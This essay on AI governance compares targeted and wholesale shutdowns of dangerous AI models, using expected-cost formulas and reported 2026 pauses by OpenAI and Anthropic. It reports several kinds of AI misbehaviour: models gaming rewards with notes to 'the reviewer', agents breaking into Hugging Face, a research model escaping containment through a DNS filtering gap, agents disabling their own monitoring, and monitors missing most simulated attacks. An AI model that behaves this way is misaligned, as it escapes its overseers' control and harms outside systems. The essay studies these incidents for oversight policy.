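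A test is much less useful against a model that hides its misbehaviour. If the test catches only one faulty model in five, a substitute that passes still has a 55% chance of being faulty. Using a third model as the examiner can also mislead, because it may pass a substitute for being similar to itself. Goel and colleagues had models grade one another's answers and found that they gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a Llama model as right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate.

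The company also needs to know what to test for. General security monitoring, rather than a search for deception, alerted AISI to agents that were deceiving strangers. The monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's staff stopped every run within an hour, then spent days reading the records to learn what had happened. A company that suspects its model before anyone knows what is wrong has nothing specific to test the substitute for, so it must decide whether to switch based on where the two models came from.

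## Whether a cheaper option makes responders act in time

In every example so far, the payments company has acted earlier when stopping its model became cheaper. The formula guarantees that result because it describes a company that weighs costs against risks and has only one kind of shutdown to consider. A government facing a dangerous model may be able to choose between stopping that model and ordering a wholesale shutdown. If stopping the one model costs little, the government may act on weaker evidence, but it may also put off a wholesale shutdown it would otherwise have ordered.

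### Choosing between two shutdowns

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, and let L be the loss if it is real and nobody acts. A wholesale shutdown causes a loss of C and, we assume for simplicity, removes the danger completely. A targeted shutdown causes a loss of c and removes a share e of the risk, where e replaces s in the earlier formula.

Doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. A targeted shutdown costs c plus the remaining risk, (1 − e)pL. The targeted shutdown is therefore better than doing nothing when

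p > c / (eL)

and the wholesale shutdown is better than the targeted one when

p > (C − c) / ((1 − e)L)

With invented values of 1,000 for L, 100 for C, 5 for c and 0.5 for e, responders who have only the wholesale option would use it once p rose above 10%. Responders who also have the targeted option would use that once p rose above 1%, but would not use the wholesale option until p rose above 19%.

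Waiting until 19% is correct if e is 0.5. But if e is actually 0.2, the right threshold for a wholesale shutdown is 95/800, or about 12%. Responders who believe e is 0.5 will therefore take too small a step between 12% and 19%. The table gives the expected cost of each choice.

| Probability of danger | Do nothing | Targeted, e = 0.5 | Targeted, e = 0.2 | Wholesale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 7.5 | 9 | 100 |
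| 5% | 50 | 30 | 45 | 100 |
| 15% | 150 | 80 | 125 | 100 |
| 25% | 250 | 130 | 205 | 100 |

The targeted option leads responders to act earlier but delays full action, and the harm comes from overrating e. When p is 15%, responders who overrate e lose 125, compared with 100 under a wholesale shutdown. When p is 5%, even the weak targeted shutdown reduces their loss by 5, because they would otherwise have done nothing. If these were the only two kinds of scare, the option would do more good than harm as long as the 5% scares were more than five times as common as the 15% ones. That seems plausible, since weak suspicions are usually more common than strong ones, but the extra loss from overrating e grows as p rises, reaching 57 just below 19%.

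Underestimating e also increases losses. If e is 0.5 but responders think it is 0.2, they shut everything down at 15% and lose 100 instead of 80. Overestimating e is probably more common, though, because whoever ordered the targeted shutdown wants it to have worked.

### Starting small and escalating

Responders don't have to choose only once. They can stop one model, watch what happens and stop the rest if the danger continues. Suppose the targeted shutdown either removes the whole danger, with probability e, or removes none of it. Let q be the chance that a failure becomes visible early enough for a wholesale shutdown to prevent the loss. Starting small then has an expected cost of

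c + p(1 − e)(qC + (1 − q)L)

With p at 15% and e at 0.2, starting small is better than switching off all AI immediately if q is above 23%. With p at 50%, q has to be above 85%. Starting small therefore makes sense when the suspicion is weak, even if responders will probably miss the failure, but when the suspicion is strong they need to be fairly sure of seeing it.

Officials have to notice a problem early enough to decide what to do and then do it. Suppose a failure will cause harm in six weeks unless someone stops it. If the failure takes four weeks to show, officials take two more to agree, and the shutdown takes another week, they finish a week too late, even though they noticed the problem two weeks before the harm.

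The value of q also depends on the fault. If a substitute misjudges payments, shops will complain within days. A model that hides its misbehaviour may give no sign, and the companies' own checks offer limited reassurance. Anthropic admitted, when writing about its models' attacks on outside systems during tests, that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment that severe. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the company also tried its monitoring system ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The system missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. Repeating the check would therefore not have helped with half the attacks. Testers had designed the attacks specially, however, so ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to catch.

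Responders are more likely to escalate in time if they agree beforehand on what would justify it. The following signs would:

- The harm continues after the suspect model is off, so responders may have stopped the wrong one or missed a copy.
- The substitute starts doing the same thing.
- Testers find new ways around the restrictions that were supposed to contain the model.
- A model tampers with its monitoring, so a lack of bad news is no longer reassuring.
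- Responders still can't explain the fault by a date they set in advance.

A deadline is useful because the other signs might never appear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a deadline the company uses for individual training and test runs. When its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the run instead of continuing to discuss whether the breach is real.

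A government could apply the same default to escalation: a wider shutdown would follow on a set date unless someone had shown that the narrow one had worked. Getting agreement to this would be much harder, because pausing one run costs OpenAI little, whereas in the example a wholesale shutdown costs twenty times as much as a targeted one.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their own work several times in 2026 because of safety worries. Most of these pauses affected training and testing, so no bank or hospital lost a service it relied on. The pauses are therefore a poor test of the dependence objection, but they show whether companies use a way of stopping that causes little disruption when they have one.

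Some of the smallest pauses came before any outsider had reported harm. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in February the company discarded three days of training on an early Mythos model that had started to game its rewards. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that never mentioned one, and had learned to add excessive disclaimers to score well for honesty. In April, Anthropic froze changes to the environments in which its models practise tasks for about a month, and staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments.

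OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar pause. The company had let some staff use a model trained to work on one problem for a long time. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI withdrew it, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access. IT Brief New Zealand reports that in one case the model tried to clear stuck programs with a command that would have killed every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran.

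The best-known pause came late. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments on 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems. By then, Hugging Face had known about the intrusion for nearly a week, according to the dates in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI told Axios that its newer monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The delay therefore seems to have come from not noticing the danger, a problem that a less disruptive shutdown option doesn't solve.

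After the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code and reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. That pause lasted two weeks, but its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. Work on products for customers continued, Fortune (2026) reported.

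The pause was expensive, though less so than a wider one would have been. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research", and experts told Fortune that the computing for its investigation alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

On 7 August, OpenAI also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, because of its hacking ability. Astra had played no part in the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release and that the large training run had restarted on 28 August. The company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

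Anthropic's summer pauses followed its own incidents, including the AISI test in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets. The company stopped outside testing of unreleased models' hacking skills and briefly stopped its own. It also paused riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks while it built a system to block escape attempts as they happened. By 31 August, both kinds of testing and most of the training had resumed, but some of the riskiest training environments were still off. Nolan (2026) noted that Anthropic was the second leading company to disclose such a pause. None of the steps Anthropic described took a released model away from ordinary customers.

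### The September halt

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a research model got out of a training environment that was supposed to be offline. It used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into internet addresses, to ask an outside chatbot a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff should have stopped the run about two hours earlier.

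OpenAI responded with a wider halt than it had ordered in the summer. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. It also abandoned the model involved and planned a new training run. On 28 September, it halted the rollout of a newer version of its flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

The halt lasted eleven days, according to cash.ch's *Nach Hacks*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, which suggests that customers kept access to the released models throughout.

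In late October, OpenAI explained why the summer's measures had not been enough. After the Hugging Face break-in, it had cut many of the connections between its training systems and the internet but kept some for jobs such as logging and checking passwords. It later had AI agents attack the remaining connections. The agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety evaluators, found more weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without internet access, using a stored copy of web content that it calls an "offline world".

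This looks a lot like overrating e. In August, OpenAI decided its new controls were strong enough to restart its largest run, although nearly every connection it had left open offered models some way out. The episode is also a case of successful escalation, because the September failure became visible within minutes, did little known harm and led to a broader restriction. But that outcome depended on the model seeking help from a chatbot. Another model might have done something worse during the two and a half hours when the shutdown wasn't working.

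Days after the restart, OpenAI's agents twice weakened the systems that monitor them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

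Substitutes don't reduce the main risk of this delay, which is that Anthropic loses ground to its competitors. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If all of them waited six weeks, none would fall behind the others, although Chinese companies might catch up. This is one reason to expect companies to pause sooner by agreement than alone. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though a share price can move for many reasons on a single day.

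Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the shorter wait to competition and investors' demands for new models.

### Whether the pauses came early or replaced larger ones

In the second half of the year, the companies seemed to need less and less reason to stop. OpenAI's July pause followed a break-in at another company, its September halt followed an unauthorised question to a chatbot, and Anthropic's November delay followed no particular event. One would expect this pattern if companies act sooner when they have less to lose by pausing.

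But the models also became more capable, which raised both the probability of danger and the possible loss. A Senate investigation and a series of embarrassing disclosures gave the companies further reasons to look careful. Nobody knows how often a company considered a pause and decided against it, because companies publish only the pauses they carry out.

Two decisions by Anthropic suggest that cost alone doesn't determine whether a company acts. Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5, but weeks later it paused some of its own training without being ordered to. Withdrawing the model would have been fairly cheap, as the pause was, but in the case of the pause the company had seen the evidence of danger in its own records.

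The smaller pauses may also have replaced deeper changes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI for withdrawing its long-running model and describing the failures in detail. But he complained that people had grown used to misaligned models and now expected companies to respond only when the misalignment interfered with a product. If he is right, each pause fixes the behaviour that caused trouble but not the underlying tendency, so e is lower than it looks.

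Anthropic has some evidence that its own repairs go deeper than that. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that let models cheat. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to complete its tasks. Anthropic's released models didn't behave as badly in the same simulations, which suggests that removing such environments in the spring helped. The removal didn't prevent the summer's incidents, and Anthropic suspects that the flaws it missed contributed to them.

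It is harder to show that any of these pauses replaced a wholesale one. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so Anthropic would probably not have chosen a full stop if the six-week delay had been unavailable. The 14-day wait is more likely to have replaced a wholesale pause, because the person who introduced it thinks a longer wait would be better, but the alternative may still have been no wait at all.

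### False alarms and political orders

A cheap shutdown is also easier to use when nothing is wrong. In the example, responders stop a model once there is a 1% chance that it is dangerous. If they stopped 100 models right at that threshold, about 99 would be harmless. The 100 shutdowns would cost 500 and prevent an expected loss of 500, so the responders would break even despite the frequent false alarms.

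The trade-off gets worse if responders ignore costs that fall on other people. If a regulator made the payments company switch models ten times in a year, the regulator would pay nothing and the company would lose $50 million, as much as it would from one shutdown with no substitute, although practice would probably make each switch cheaper.

OpenAI warns Astra's users that its safety checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, even work with no obvious connection to hacking. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may get a chance to review the action and continue. Through the API, the task stops, so a company could find an overnight job half finished the next morning. If this happens often enough, the company has a reason to move to a provider with weaker checks.

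False alarms can also lead people to ignore real ones. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept the environments in use too long. OpenAI made the first controls on its long-running model deliberately strict and later adjusted them to interrupt less often. Such adjustments make each alarm more believable, but the company may miss more real problems.

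Narrower shutdowns can also limit the damage from false alarms. MuleSoft, a software business owned by Salesforce, sells a product that, according to Axios, can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. A false alarm about one request does very little harm, so the operator can tolerate many of them. Stopping the whole account should require much stronger evidence.

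Political misuse is a different problem, because the official who orders the shutdown may know that the danger is small. Dependence on AI gives some protection against this, since a president who turned off all AI to punish one company would damage the whole economy and anger almost everyone. Stopping only that company's models would harm and anger far fewer people, especially if its customers could easily switch providers, and its rivals would gain business.

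Suspicion of political motives, like the suspicion Rozenshtein describes over the June order, could cause delay even if it is unfair. A company that thinks the last order was political will question the evidence for the next one. If the danger cited in the next order is real, the dispute could last until it is too late for a shutdown to work.

An expiry date would make such a power harder to abuse. For example, an order could lapse after two weeks unless the government produced new evidence. The government could also be required to run the same test on rivals' models before renewing the order. If only the suspect model failed, the company would have less reason to call the order political. If the rivals' models failed too, responders would learn that stopping one company had removed little of the danger, and they would have to decide whether to stop the others or let the first one back.
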